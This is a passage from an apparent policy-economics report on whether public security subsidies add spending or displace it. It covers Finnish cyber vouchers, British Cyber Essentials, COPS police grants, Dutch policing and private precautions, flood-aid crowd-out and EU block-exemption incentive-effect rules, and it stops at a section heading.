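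The two headline numbers also measure different things. On the same measure, 9 percent of firms with small vouchers and 16 percent of firms with large ones said they would have done most or all of the work anyway. The 16 percent is two of 12 firms, and at the small-voucher rate it would have been about one. A difference of one firm is no evidence that large vouchers had more deadweight.

The 12 replies also do not establish that deadweight was low, because half of the 24 recipients of Traficom's large vouchers did not reply. The share of recipients that would have done most of the work anyway could be as low as 8 percent (2 of 24), if none of the firms that did not reply would have done so, or as high as 58 percent (14 of 24), if all of them would have.

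Uitto and colleagues recommend awarding large vouchers competitively and perhaps requiring companies to pay a larger share, arguing that many of the large projects would have gone ahead without support. Other evidence supports this advice better than the two replies do. Companies with large vouchers already matched or exceeded the Finnish average on most security measures before receiving the money, and research subsidies have often displaced more private spending in large firms than in small ones.

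### Own money and earlier purchases

The evaluators also report that the vouchers "leveraged" at least €3.3 million of the companies' own money. This figure is the companies' total contribution to the projects, including money that some would have spent without a voucher. Small vouchers averaged about €14,000, and the evaluators estimate that these firms added about €8,000 each. If a typical project therefore cost €22,000 and the firm would have done half of it unaided, the firm would have spent €11,000 of its own money without the voucher, compared with €8,000 with it. The private response is then about −0.21 per euro of voucher, and the total effect is about 0.79.

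For these average amounts, any firm that would have done more than about 36 percent of the project on its own has reduced its own spending. A firm can thus answer "part" quite truthfully, appear among the 91 percent, contribute to the €3.3 million, and still have used some of the voucher to replace its own money. (The amounts are rough because some companies filled in their financial reports incompletely.)

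Among firms that said the project would not have happened without support, 72 percent of those with small vouchers and 64 percent of those with large vouchers also said that the money had brought the measures forward by more than a year. These answers conflict, because a voucher cannot bring forward a purchase that would never have happened. Many of these firms probably meant that they would not have made the purchase yet.

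A delay of that length matters when attacks are frequent, but much less than a permanent difference would. If a firm would have installed the same monitoring system 18 months later without the voucher, a five-year evaluation should credit the voucher with 18 months of extra protection, or 30 percent of the period. That firm could still have told the evaluators that nothing would have happened without the money. The same problem affects both surveys, since 73 percent of firms in the technology program reported an acceleration of at least a year and the rest reported six to twelve months.

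Some voucher recipients would also soon have had to make similar improvements by law, even without the subsidy. In April 2025, obligations took effect in Finland under NIS2, a European Union directive that requires organizations in 18 critical sectors to manage their cyber risks. The evaluators describe the voucher as a way to help small firms prepare for the directive.

Customers were also becoming more demanding, partly because of a widely reported leak of patient data from the Finnish therapy company Vastaamo. Uitto and colleagues interviewed four companies and report that interviewees thought it would be very difficult to stay in the market without the improvements they had made. This suggests that the companies had reason to pay for the improvements themselves. They may have lacked the cash, but in that case the voucher probably affected when they bought the improvements more than whether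 they did.

### Before-and-after comparisons

In both programs, the evaluators also asked firms which security measures they had before and after their projects, and compared the answers with European statistics on Finnish companies. Firms that received small vouchers started well below the national average on almost every measure and finished above it on most. The largest gains were in regular risk assessments, security testing and systems that detect suspicious activity. Firms that received technology grants had similar results.

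This is decent evidence that the small vouchers reached firms with weak security, but less convincing evidence of what the money added, because firms that lag behind have the most room to improve and were facing the same customers and the same new law. The national average covered only 2024, so the comparison does not show how fast similar firms without vouchers were improving. Firms may also have remembered their old defenses as worse than they were.

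Evidence that the subsidies reduced attacks is weaker still. About 29 percent of firms with small vouchers said the project had greatly reduced cyberattacks and breaches, but only 12 percent said they had measured concrete benefits from it. The evaluators note that many companies lack the systems or logs to count attacks exactly. They also warn that surveys and interviews like theirs cannot verify causal effects.

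Traficom's checks on spending caught some relabeling. Some companies had applied for money to buy laptops, tablets, printers and servers, which the agency considered general business equipment. Sixty-eight companies returned about €430,000, or 7 percent of the money, though often because they had run out of time or a supplier was too busy. Checking invoices cannot detect displacement, since an invoice for a genuine security test looks the same whether or not the firm had already planned to buy the test.

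### The opposite answer in Britain

British researchers got nearly the opposite answer when they asked firms a similar question about a certificate instead of a grant. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organizations with five kinds of basic protection: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defenses against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology ministry (DSIT), researchers surveyed current and former certificate holders, asking to what extent they would have put each protection in place if they had never become certified.

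The 534 organizations that answered rated how fully they would have put five protections in place without the subsidy, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, and the most common answer was 10 for every protection. Small and large organizations did not differ significantly. The ratings are not probabilities, but if one treats 1 as zero percent and 10 as 100 percent, the organizations thought they would have done 82 to 91 percent of the work anyway, which leaves 9 to 18 percent as additional.

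The Finnish and British results can differ this much partly because respondents had different interests. Consultants hired by Traficom asked Finnish firms about money Traficom had given them, and respondents to the voucher survey called for such funding to continue. A firm that admits it would have paid anyway gives the agency a reason to stop the funding. The British organizations had no grant to defend, and saying they would have had firewalls anyway could make them look well run.

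The wording also matters, because the Finnish question was about the measures in a specific project, which the firm had designed with the grant in mind. A firm could truthfully say it would not have carried out that project without the grant, even if it would have bought other protection with its own money. The British question was about broad categories such as defenses against malicious software, which most organizations have in some form. An organization could give itself a 9 for software updates while leaving a few old machines unpatched.

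One large British business told researchers that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Among certificate holders, 85 percent said the scheme had directly improved their understanding of security risks, and 76 percent had taken precautions beyond those required. These answers are hard to reconcile with the holders' high ratings, which imply that they would have done almost everything without the scheme. DSIT offers two explanations for the ratings: certified organizations may have been unusually careful to begin with, or they may be overestimating what they would have done.

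The behavior of uncertified companies provides a rough check. In a separate 2023 British survey, 61 percent of large businesses and 42 percent of medium-sized ones reported having all five protections, but only about 31 and 13 percent held the certificate. If every certified business had all five, so did about 44 percent of uncertified large businesses and 34 percent of uncertified medium-sized ones.

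Those shares are much lower than the ratings suggest. They are a stricter test because they count only businesses with all five protections, and uncertified businesses may care less about security. Still, a large minority of companies adopt the protections without the certificate.

The researchers also surveyed 516 organizations that had never held the certificate, but this comparison group was of limited use. Only 6 percent of the organizations they telephoned took part, and the researchers could not match those respondents in detail with certified organizations. Uncertified organizations were about as confident in their own security as certified ones but much less worried about an attack (3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8). Confidence is a poor measure of protection if learning about security makes people more aware of the protection they lack.

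The most common main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35 percent). This makes the hypothetical question harder to answer, because an organization asked to imagine that it had never become certified may imagine that it never bid for the contract, or that it kept the contract and met the same requirements another way.

Recipient surveys can still be useful. In the Dutch voucher lottery, firms' answers came close to the measured difference between winners and losers, perhaps because the researchers asked about one recent and specific purchase. A security funder could likewise ask, for each item in the application, whether the firm had already budgeted for it, when the firm would have bought it without the grant, and how much it would have spent. Asking before the winners are announced would allow the funder to include firms that later receive nothing.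 Applicants would still have a reason to exaggerate their need, so the funder would want to check a sample of answers against budgets and board minutes.

### Ireland's grants

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its own grant program, which paid 80 percent of the cost of security improvements at small and medium-sized companies. Over three rounds, 50 of 116 applications succeeded, and grants totaled about €1.74 million (NCSC 2026). The review concludes that the program improved security at all 50 companies, but it gives no measurements from before or after, and the Centre did not ask what the companies would have done without the grants.

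In the list of grants, 17 of the 50 were between €39,000 and €40,000 and none was larger, although the stated maximum was €60,000. This suggests that a limit of €40,000 applied in practice and that many companies sized their projects to reach it. A €40,000 grant covers 80 percent of a €50,000 project. In the basic Gordon-Loeb model, such a capped grant is all deadweight for a company that would have spent more than €50,000 anyway, but it could considerably expand a much smaller security budget. Telling the two cases apart would require data on each company's earlier spending.

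The program required each company to undergo an independent security review before applying. The review cost €3,000, of which the state paid 80 percent, and it identified the company's weaknesses and recommended improvements. Successful and unsuccessful applicants should therefore both have a written assessment from before the grants, which is more useful than what most funders have collected.

Repeating the review a year or two later would show which weaknesses each company had fixed. Doing this for 50 companies with grants and 50 without would cost about €300,000, or 17 percent of what the grants cost. The evaluator would first have to find out why applications failed, particularly in the first round, when 21 of 23 did. A company rejected over a missing form makes a better comparison than one rejected because its plan made no sense. Some companies may have failed in one round and succeeded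 in the next.

### Cameras and fences in Canada

Canada's Security Infrastructure Program subsidizes physical protection for places of worship, schools and community centers at risk of hate crime. During its pilot from 2007 to 2010, it had $3 million and paid up to half the cost of items such as cameras, fences, lighting and alarms, up to $100,000 per project. An organization could not receive other government money for the same project. Public Safety Canada's *2009-2010 Evaluation of the Security Infrastructure Program (Pilot)* covers continued need, fit with government priorities and federal responsibilities, results, and efficiency, but none of these headings covers what recipients would have bought without the program.

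The evaluators treated the number of applications as evidence that the program was needed. But a half-price offer on cameras will attract both organizations that cannot afford them at full price and organizations that were about to buy them anyway, and the number of applications does not show how many of each applied.

Some of the selection criteria may have favored organizations that could have paid for the security measures themselves. Reviewers considered whether the applicant could manage the project and maintain the equipment, and every applicant had to pay the other half of the cost. These requirements are sensible, since equipment must be maintained to be useful, but they make it harder for a poor congregation that could not have bought any protection alone to receive a grant. The evaluation gives lack of resources as a possible reason why some cities produced so few applications.

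Most recipients reported no new incidents after installing their equipment. That would have been likely anyway, because the police recorded only 785 hate crimes in the whole country in 2007, and most buildings escape such an attack in any given year. A few cases showed more directly that the equipment worked. At one building, protective film kept the windows from shattering when someone fired a pellet gun. At another, staff watching the cameras called the police in time to prevent a crime. But the organizations might have installed the equipment without a grant.

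The evaluators hoped that a mature program would make it possible to compare hate-crime trends in areas that received different amounts of support. This would be difficult with police figures, because Canadians reported only about 40 percent of hate crimes. If new cameras led more victims to report crimes, the areas that received the most support could appear to become more dangerous.

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the National Crime Prevention Strategy* excluded the Security Infrastructure Program and scheduled a separate evaluation for the 2025–26 fiscal year. Purchase dates alone will not be enough to identify deadweight in Canada's newer grants. Public Safety Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a Toronto congregation whose project had approval to start in September 2025, although the two sides did not sign the agreement until March 2026. Someone who saw only the signing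 date could conclude that the congregation had gone ahead without waiting for public support.

### Comparison groups that nobody used

Finland and Canada both had lists of organizations that applied for a security grant but did not get one. These organizations had a project in mind, as the recipients did, so they make a much better comparison group than organizations that never applied.

The Finnish voucher offers the largest comparison group. Traficom received 771 applications and funded 313 in order of arrival, without scoring them. Applicants had claimed the whole budget before the agency could hold its planned information sessions. Firms that applied shortly before the money ran out probably resembled those that applied shortly after, though first-day applicants may have been more likely to have a project ready than firms that applied weeks later.

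An evaluator could therefore treat the moment when the money ran out as a cutoff, much as other researchers have used application scores. The evaluator would first remove applications that Traficom would have rejected anyway, including late ones that it may never have examined. The small and large vouchers would need separate cutoffs because at most a third of the budget could go to large ones. The evaluator would then find out which of the measures listed in each application the firm had in place, when it bought them and what it paid.

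Suppose that, two years later, firms just before the cutoff had spent an average of €22,000 on these measures, including a €14,000 voucher, and firms just after it had spent €11,000. The total effect would be 0.79, as in the earlier example. If, after four years, the unfunded firms had spent €20,000 in total and the funded firms had spent nothing more, the total effect would have fallen to 0.14, and the voucher would mostly have brought spending forward. Researchers could detect this change with two rounds of data on both groups, but not with a survey of recipients soon after the project.

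A fairly small study could answer the basic question. If 95 of 100 funded firms and 50 of 100 unfunded firms had carried out their plans, the estimated effect would be 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Measuring an effect on serious breaches would require far more firms.

The Finnish technology grants suit an ordinary score cutoff study because officials scored the eligible applications for relevance, implementation and impact, and funded the best. The first round is of little use, since 13 of 17 applicants won. In the second, 37 of 170 won, leaving 133 unsuccessful applicants, some of them ineligible. But few applicants would have scored close to the cutoff. With 15 firms on each side and the same results as above, the margin of error would be about 28 points, small enough to rule out complete deadweight but too large to distinguish a program that is 40 percent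 additional from one that is 60 percent additional.

Canada could have run an even better comparison. In the pilot's third round, the department had approved 43 projects, and another 46 met the criteria but were awaiting a decision. Funding all 46 would have cost $1.3 million, but only about $0.6 million remained. The department could have allocated the remaining money by lottery and later compared the winners with the losers. With around 20 winners, the result would have been imprecise, but it would at least have addressed what would have happened without the grants.

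The evaluators instead advised the department to rank future applications by urgency and risk, and the department agreed. Unlike a lottery, ranking gives priority to the organizations in greatest danger. It also creates a cutoff that later research can use, as long as officials keep the scores of rejected applicants.

Rejected applicants are an imperfect guide to what recipients would have done without the grant. Some may put off buying protection in the hope of winning the next round, which makes the grant look more effective than it is. This would be a particular problem with the 46 Canadian projects while their applications were pending. Others may find public money elsewhere, which makes the grant look less effective. Finland's two programs overlapped, so a firm that failed to get a technology grant could have received a voucher. An evaluator would need to match the two lists of recipients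 to identify such firms.

Unsuccessful applicants also have little reason to answer questions from an agency that turned them down. Before choosing the winners, a funder can reduce this problem by asking every applicant to agree to a short, paid follow-up. Uitto and colleagues recommend that Traficom collect standard figures on incidents, response times, training and audit results from the companies it supports. Collecting the same figures from rejected applicants would cost little more, and the agency already has their contact details.

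## Whether public protection displaces local budgets and private precautions

Staffing and budget records can reveal displacement that grant recipients would not admit to or might not notice. These records are much better for police forces than for private security, and the most useful ones come from American cities that received federal money to hire police officers. Cities can be just as tempted as companies to take a grant for something they were going to buy anyway.

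Public protection can also displace private effort even when no grant is involved. If the state puts more police on the streets, residents may take fewer precautions of their own. This breaks no rule and may even be welcome.

### Officers funded and officers added

In 1994, Congress created the Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) grant program to put 100,000 more police officers on the street. Its hiring grants paid up to 75 percent of the cost of a new officer for three years. *COPS and crime* (Evans and Owens, 2007) puts the total at almost $5 billion for 64,000 officers.

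The law forbids supplanting, which means using federal money to replace local money. In a 1999 audit report, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General quotes guidance that hiring under the program had to be "in addition to, and not in lieu of, previous hiring plans". A city therefore had to hire as many officers with its own money as it would have without the grant.

Evans and Owens followed 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001 and compared the size of each police force with the number of officers that COPS had recently funded there. For each funded officer, the force grew by about 0.7 officers. Weisburst (2019), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, studied nearly 7,000 municipalities and accounted for cities choosing whether to apply. An earlier version of that study estimated an increase of about 0.65 officers per funded officer.

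Mello (2018), in *More COPS, Less Crime*, had a better comparison group, the cities that applied and lost. In 2009, an economic stimulus law raised the COPS hiring budget from less than $20 million a year to $1 billion, and the new grants covered each officer's full entry-level pay and benefits. The COPS office scored applicants on crime and financial need, then funded the highest scorers. Mello compared changes in 4,327 cities above and below the cutoffs. The average grant paid for 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents. By 2010, cities above the cutoff had gained about 0.94 more officers per 10,000 residents than the others, or 0.55 for each officer funded.

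| Study | Period measured | Officers added per officer funded |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Owens | 1990–2001 | 0.7 |
| Weisburst | 1994–2014 | 0.65 |
| Mello | 2010 | 0.55 |
| Mello | Average for 2009–2014 | 0.43 |

*The ratios for Mello divide the estimated increase by the average grant.*

The last figure is low partly because it includes years after the three-year grants ended, and because some losing cities won grants later. Mello's cost estimate allows for this by counting officer-years. It assumes that winners kept 0.8 extra officers per 10,000 residents for four years, or 3.2 officer-years. The grants paid for 5.1 officer-years (1.7 officers for three years), so the ratio is 0.63, close to the earlier studies' estimates.

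Police forces in the cities that won grants grew only slightly after 2009. Most of the difference between winning and losing cities arose because the losing cities, hit by the recession, cut their forces sharply. The grants prevented cuts in the winning cities, so comparing those cities' forces before and after the grants would greatly understate the effect of the money.

Cook, Kapustin and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of COPS Office Funding on Sworn Force Levels*, studied the same grants but compared only agencies close to the cutoff. Winning a grant raised the size of the force by 1.9 percent in 2009. This is much smaller than the typical grant, which Mello puts at about 6 percent of the force, but fewer than half of the winners had finished hiring by the end of September, a month before the count. The estimate for 2010 was similar but not statistically significant, and those for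 2011 and 2012 were smaller. Mello distrusts a simple cutoff comparison for these grants because cities just above the line were larger and had higher unemployment than those just below it, though Mello's estimate changes little when the sample includes only cities near the cutoff.

The early grants paid only part of an officer's cost, so an increase of 0.7 officers per funded officer means that cities diverted less than 30 percent of the money. Suppose an officer costs $60,000 a year and the grant pays $45,000. If the force grows by 0.7 officers, total spending on officers rises by $42,000, so the city has cut its own spending by $3,000. Per dollar of grant, the total effect is 0.93 and the city's own response is −0.07. The city has still broken its promise to add a whole officer, which would have required $15,000 of its own money. The 2009 grants required no local contribution, so an increase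 of 0.55 officers per funded officer implies a local response of about −0.45.

### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's office audited 149 recipients between 1996 and 1998. Of the 147 it checked for supplanting, 60 (41 percent) showed signs of it. The office lists 27 that budgeted for fewer local positions after receiving a grant, 7 that used grants to pay officers they already employed, 22 that were slow to fill vacancies, and 35 that did not meet the matching requirement. Some recipients had several of these problems.

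A city that fails to provide matching funds breaks the rules, but this does not establish that it would have hired the same officers without the grant. Because of the overlaps, between 27 and 56 recipients (18 to 38 percent) showed one of the other three signs. Those signs are suggestive at best, since a city might budget for fewer officers because its tax revenue has fallen, and a police department might be slow to fill vacancies because it cannot find recruits.

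The sample was not random either, because the COPS office had referred many of the recipients it considered risky. However, the auditors chose 46 of the 149 recipients themselves and found similar problems among them.

The audits and the statistical studies measure different things, so a 41 percent rate of suspected supplanting is compatible with 0.7 added officers per funded officer. Audits identify individual cities that seem to have broken the rule, which a funder needs to know to recover misused grants, but they do not estimate how many officers the whole program added. The statistical studies estimate the average effect, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to continue the program, but they cannot identify which cities displaced their own money.

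Some displacement may have come later. The auditors found that 58 percent of the recipients they checked either had no good-faith plan to keep the new positions or said they would not keep them. Cities had to maintain the positions for only one budget cycle after the grant ended. In a later audit of the whole program, the office examined grants that funded about 41,800 officers and were due to expire before the end of fiscal year 1999. If cities did only the minimum, at least 26,518 of those officers would be gone a year later.

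A city could also keep a funded position while its force shrank back to its old size. An auditor who checked only whether the funded positions still existed would miss this. *Impact Evaluation of COPS Grants in Large Cities* (Muhlhausen 2006) cites a national survey in which 37 percent of recipients planned to pay for the new officers with money freed when other officers left, and 20 percent planned to cut other positions.

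### A dispute about large cities

Muhlhausen makes the main case that the grants failed, in a study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The study examined police spending in 58 large cities from 1990 to 1999. Cities that received larger grants did not spend significantly more on police, and Muhlhausen concluded that they had used federal money to replace their own.

That conclusion depends on whether the spending figures include the grants. Muhlhausen acknowledges that they may include some grant money and that the amount is unclear. As with the research subsidies, a finding of no effect could therefore mean either complete displacement or no displacement.

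The study would have had trouble detecting an effect in any case. The grants averaged about $5 per resident a year, an amount hard to distinguish from other changes in a large city's police budget. Only one of the 58 cities had received no grants at all, so there was almost no comparison group.

Muhlhausen also cites audits of 35 of these cities, which found that nine had supplanted local funds. Newark received money to hire 249 officers and then reduced its force by 142. The grant may well have displaced local spending, but that depends on how many officers Newark would have cut without it. If the city would have cut 391, the grant was fully additional. That assumption is extreme, but many of the cities that won grants in 2009 faced smaller cuts of the same kind.

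Other studies of large cities disagree. Muhlhausen reports that Evans and Owens found an increase of 0.95 officers per funded officer in cities with more than 250,000 people, which implies almost no displacement. Congressional auditors found no significant effect on officer numbers in cities with more than 150,000 people. It is unclear whether displacement was greater in large cities than in small ones.

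The national total is similarly uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *What Taxpayers Should Ask About COPS* estimates that the program had added between 6,231 and 39,617 officers by 1998, and cites an Urban Institute estimate of 36,300 to 37,500. The Heritage range is wide because, although the United States counts its police officers every year, nobody counted the officers cities would have hired without the program.

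Counting officers can also miss displacement elsewhere in a police budget. Mello found no measurable rise in police spending per resident among the cities with spending data, even though officer numbers rose. Spending may have risen too little to detect, or some departments may have hired the officers and spent less on overtime or equipment. In the second case, officer counts would overstate the grants' additionality.

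### Why grants stick

Simple economic theory predicts far more displacement than most of these studies found. Suppose a city already spends $20 million on police and receives another $1 million for the same purpose. It can cut its own contribution by $1 million and leave the police no worse off, so the grant effectively gives the city $1 million to use as it likes. The theory predicts that the city will treat this money like a $1 million rise in its residents' incomes. If residents want 5 cents of each extra dollar of income to go to the police, police spending will rise by $50,000 and the remaining $950,000 will go to other services or lower taxes.

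In practice, such grants usually raise spending on their intended purpose by much more than this. Economists call it the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands. Cook and colleagues note that many studies have found it, although theory predicts that local governments will shift their own money elsewhere.

The results of the police grants are consistent with a flypaper effect, but they could have other explanations. A grant that pays 75 percent of the cost of an extra officer makes extra officers cheaper, so even the simple theory predicts that some cities will hire more. The ban on supplanting may also have deterred some cities from cutting their own budgets, although enforcement was weak. Auditors found that 94 percent of the recipients they checked had failed to submit all their financial reports on time.

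### Police and private precautions

Whether people protect themselves less when the state protects them more depends on the kind of protection they use. Clotfelter (1977), in *Public Services, Private Substitutes, and the Demand for Protection against Crime*, was one of the first economists to discuss how best to combine public and private protection when one can replace the other. Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues (2015), in *Private Protection and Public Policing*, cite two findings consistent with such substitution. Bartel (1975) found that higher public spending on protection reduced demand for private protection, and Philipson and Posner (1996) found that fewer homes had burglar alarms where public efforts against crime had improved.

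Hickey and colleagues object that the theory has concentrated on private precautions that substitute for policing. Window bars keep burglars out whether or not the police come, but an alarm that calls the police is of little use if they ignore it. Better policing could therefore make people more willing to buy alarms. However, it also reduces crime, which makes every kind of private protection less valuable.

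Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a burglary each year, and either window bars or an alarm would reduce the loss from a burglary by $8,000. Each is worth $400 a year. More police then reduce the chance of a burglary to 4 percent. The bars are now worth only $320. If the police also respond faster, so that the alarm saves $9,000 per burglary, the alarm is worth $360, which is still less than before. It becomes more valuable than before only if it saves more than $10,000. Public protection thus has to make a private measure considerably more effective before people will buy more of it. (This is a theoretical result. The preliminary version of the paper had not yet tested it on Canadian data.)

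The best measurements come from the Netherlands, where Vollaard and Koning (2009), in *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution*, found that people took fewer precautions where there were more police. According to their earlier working paper, *Estimating police effectiveness with individual victimisation data* (2005), they combined police staffing in 25 regions with survey answers from 402,463 people between 1995 and 2003, and accounted for differences between individuals and between municipalities.

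Their estimates imply that 10 percent more police would reduce the share of people who often detour around unsafe places by 5.8 percent, from 11 percent of the population to about 10.4 percent. The share who often leave valuables at home would fall from 18 to about 17.1 percent, and the share of households that often keep children indoors for safety would fall from 17 to about 16.2 percent. All three effects are statistically significant, though the last is rather imprecise.

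The design has a serious weakness because it relies almost entirely on comparing regions, which may differ in ways the survey did not record. About 95 percent of the variation in police numbers was between regions rather than over time. Vollaard and Koning argue that the Dutch funding formula reduces this problem because it used old data and mostly ignored local crime trends. But when they used changes within each municipality instead, more police were associated with more burglaries, the opposite of their main result. They had reasons to prefer the main method, but their estimates for private precautions also depend on it.

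If the estimates are right, this displacement is a benefit. A parent who lets a child play outside again is better off, and Vollaard and Koning count that in favor of the police. They also estimate that burglary falls by about 5 percent when police numbers rise by 10 percent, so people did not relax their precautions enough to cancel out the extra protection.

The same could be true of a company that drops an expensive safeguard because the state has made it unnecessary. But a company that relaxes its security also exposes its customers, while a person who stops taking detours mostly bears the risk alone. Police can also encourage private protection by giving advice, which is why Vollaard and Koning left locks and bolts out of their analysis.

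### Disaster aid and flood insurance

Government help after a loss can also displace private protection. A firm that expects the government to cover part of the damage from a breach, for example, may do less to protect itself. Flood insurance is a good test of this effect because American insurers sell it under a federal program that records how much coverage each customer buys.

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. Floods bring more aid to the places they hit and may also change how much insurance people want, so the researchers used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of the aid. They found that federal grants to households, which averaged $2,984, reduced average flood cover bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. Low-interest disaster loans had no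 consistent effect.

Although the fall in cover exceeds the grant, it does not imply more than full crowding out. Cover is the maximum that an insurer would pay, and it costs the household only a fraction of that amount. If $100 of cover costs $1 a year, a household that buys $5,000 less saves $50 a year, or less than 2 cents per dollar of the average grant. The fall was also only about 3 percent of average cover. Kousky and colleagues caution that larger grants might have different effects.

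The grants did not reduce the number of households with insurance, probably because households that accept aid have to buy a policy. Some apparently bought smaller policies instead, which the requirement did not prevent. The police grants may have had the same limitation, since cities could hire the required officers and spend less on something else.

Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal aid for cleaning up and rebuilding public infrastructure reduced the share of households with flood insurance. Because this aid does not go to households, it cannot be made conditional on their buying insurance. The contrast with household aid that carries this condition supports the idea that the insurance requirement explains the different results, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

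*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found the opposite pattern. Counties that received federal payouts had 5.2 percent more flood policies the following year, and 4.6 percent more total insured value. A flood that leads to a payout also frightens people into buying insurance, and some recipients would have had to buy it. The number of policies rose by a larger percentage than their total value, so the average policy became slightly smaller, which fits the finding by Kousky and colleagues.

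### From cities and households to companies

Police officers are about the easiest unit of security to count, but even they are hard to count accurately. Cook and colleagues cite a study of 242 large American cities that compared two official counts of police officers, one from the police and one from the Census Bureau. The yearly percentage changes in the two counts had a correlation of only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The counts agreed much better on the size of each force, but evaluating a grant requires knowing how that size changed.

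A company's security spending has no such unit. An engineer may spend a third of the week on access controls and the rest on the product, and a cloud bill rarely separates the cost of encryption from the cost of computing. If a company receives a security grant and moves some of that engineer's time back to the product, its accounts may not show the shift.

The COPS program had a similar problem with a second kind of grant, which paid for technology and civilian staff so that existing officers could spend less time on paperwork. The COPS office counted every 1,824 hours saved as one additional officer. Auditors found that 52 of 67 recipients (78 percent) could not show that they had moved officers to other work, or had no system for tracking it. Muhlhausen reports that police in Washington, D.C., were supposed to redeploy 521 officers, but the list they gave auditors had 53 names, including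 one officer who had died and ten who had retired. A grant to automate part of a company's security would depend on a similar claim about saved time, so a funder would do better to pay for specific new positions or equipment where it can.

The flypaper effect may be weaker in companies than in cities. A city council votes on its police budget in public, and residents may object if it cuts that budget after winning a grant. A company's finance director can move money between departments without announcing it. Research subsidies seem to raise firms' research spending on average, though less reliably in large firms. Evidence from cities is therefore more useful for showing that displacement can be partial than for estimating its size in a particular company.

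The Dutch results probably exaggerate how quickly a company would respond to better public protection. People who leave their valuables at home to avoid theft can start carrying them again immediately, but a company that has already rebuilt its network gains little by undoing the work. It is more likely to respond when it has to renew a contract or replace a departing employee, perhaps years later. Household insurance is a closer parallel in timing, because people decide each year how much to buy.

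State protection against foreign spies could displace some private measures and encourage others. If an intelligence agency disrupts a hacking group, companies face fewer attacks and have less reason to pay a private firm to track that group. If the agency instead tells companies what the group's tools look like, their own logs and analysts become more useful. Government background checks could replace private ones while giving companies more reason to restrict their most sensitive systems to staff who have passed them. An evaluator who looked only at a company's total security budget could see no change, even if the company had dropped some protections and added others.

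## Rules meant to ensure that a subsidy is additional

Funders rarely have an evaluation available when they decide whom to pay. They attach conditions to the grant meant to exclude spending the recipient would have done anyway, and officials check those conditions against documents. No document can show what the recipient would have spent without the grant, so every rule relies on a substitute for that information, and a recipient can meet the rule without adding anything.

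| Rule | What it requires | Record that proves compliance | How to comply without adding anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | The recipient pays a fixed share of the project | Invoices and bank statements | Submit a project that is already in the budget |
| Maintenance of past spending | The recipient's own spending does not fall below an earlier year's | Audited accounts | Use the grant for growth it had already planned |
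| Payment above a baseline | The funder pays only for spending above an agreed level | Accounts for several years | Understate the baseline, or relabel other spending |
| Application before work | The recipient applies before it starts | Dated application and first contract | Apply, then start the planned project |
| Documented counterfactual | The recipient shows what it would do without aid | Board papers, budgets, business plans | Present an option it had rejected as its real alternative |
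| Funding gap | Aid covers only the shortfall between costs and returns | Financial forecasts | Forecast high costs and low returns |
| Repayment of excess profit | The recipient returns some aid if the project beats its forecast | Accounts from later years | Meet the forecast, or book the profit elsewhere |

### Shares, floors and baselines

Cost sharing keeps out most projects that are worth almost nothing to the recipient, because few firms will pay half the price of something useless. But it does little to prevent deadweight, because the firms most willing to pay half are the ones that would have paid the full price.

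A rule that the recipient must maintain its past spending limits displacement without preventing it. Suppose a firm spent $7 million on security last year, planned to spend $10 million this year, and receives a grant of $4 million. It can spend only $7 million of its own money and still comply. Total spending is then $11 million, only $1 million more than the firm had planned, for a total effect of $0.25 per grant dollar. If attacks are increasing and most firms are raising their security budgets, a floor based on last year's spending allows a lot of displacement.

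The same floor can be too strict for a firm in trouble. If falling revenue would have cut the firm's spending to $5 million this year, it has to find another $2 million of its own to qualify for the grant. It may turn the grant down, even though the grant would have been fully additional. The COPS ban on supplanting avoided this problem by comparing a city's hiring with its plans instead of its past budget. Plans are closer to the counterfactual but harder to check.

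Paying only for spending above a baseline gives the firm a better incentive, as the Gordon-Loeb example showed, but it requires the same accounts and has the same problem with growth.

### Applying before work begins

European Union law has the most developed system of such rules. Member states normally need the European Commission's approval before they give aid to companies, because subsidies can distort competition between member states. The General Block Exemption Regulation exempts many kinds of aid from that approval. According to the Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, measures under the regulation made up 69 percent of all active aid measures in 2024, up from 41 percent in 2014.

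Article 6 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014) limits the exemption to aid with an "incentive effect". The company normally shows this by applying in writing before work on the project starts. The application must describe the project and give its dates, location and costs. Work starts with construction or with the first commitment that makes the investment hard to reverse, such as a binding order for equipment. Buying land or paying for a feasibility study doesn't count as starting work.

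The date rule excludes projects already under way when the firm applies, which are the most obvious deadweight, but it can't do much more. A firm whose board approved a new security system in March can apply in April and sign the contract the next day, without waiting for a decision. This complies with the rule, yet signing so soon is fairly good evidence that the firm did not need the aid, though it may also have been very confident of winning. A rule that made firms wait for the decision would remove that evidence and delay the projects, including those that would have happened anyway.

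A large company seeking one-off aid must also document that the aid will make the project larger, raise total spending on it or speed it up, or, for some regional aid, that the project would not otherwise take place in that region. A company can meet the condition on speed by describing a slower schedule that it would have followed without the aid. For example, it might say that it would have replaced its access controls over four years and will now do so in two. Officials then have to judge a four-year schedule that the company never had to follow.

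The Commission last amended the regulation in 2023 and planned to adopt a replacement by the end of 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, an analysis by the state aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides, the draft keeps the rule that companies must apply for aid before work starts and moves it to Article 8. Tax breaks granted automatically under objective criteria would count as having an incentive effect, as would several listed categories of aid. The draft also drops the duty to evaluate schemes with annual budgets above €150 million. Keeping the application rule while dropping these evaluations seems a bad choice, because an evaluation can sometimes measure how much a scheme added and a dated application form cannot.

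### The Dutch subsidy that changed its order

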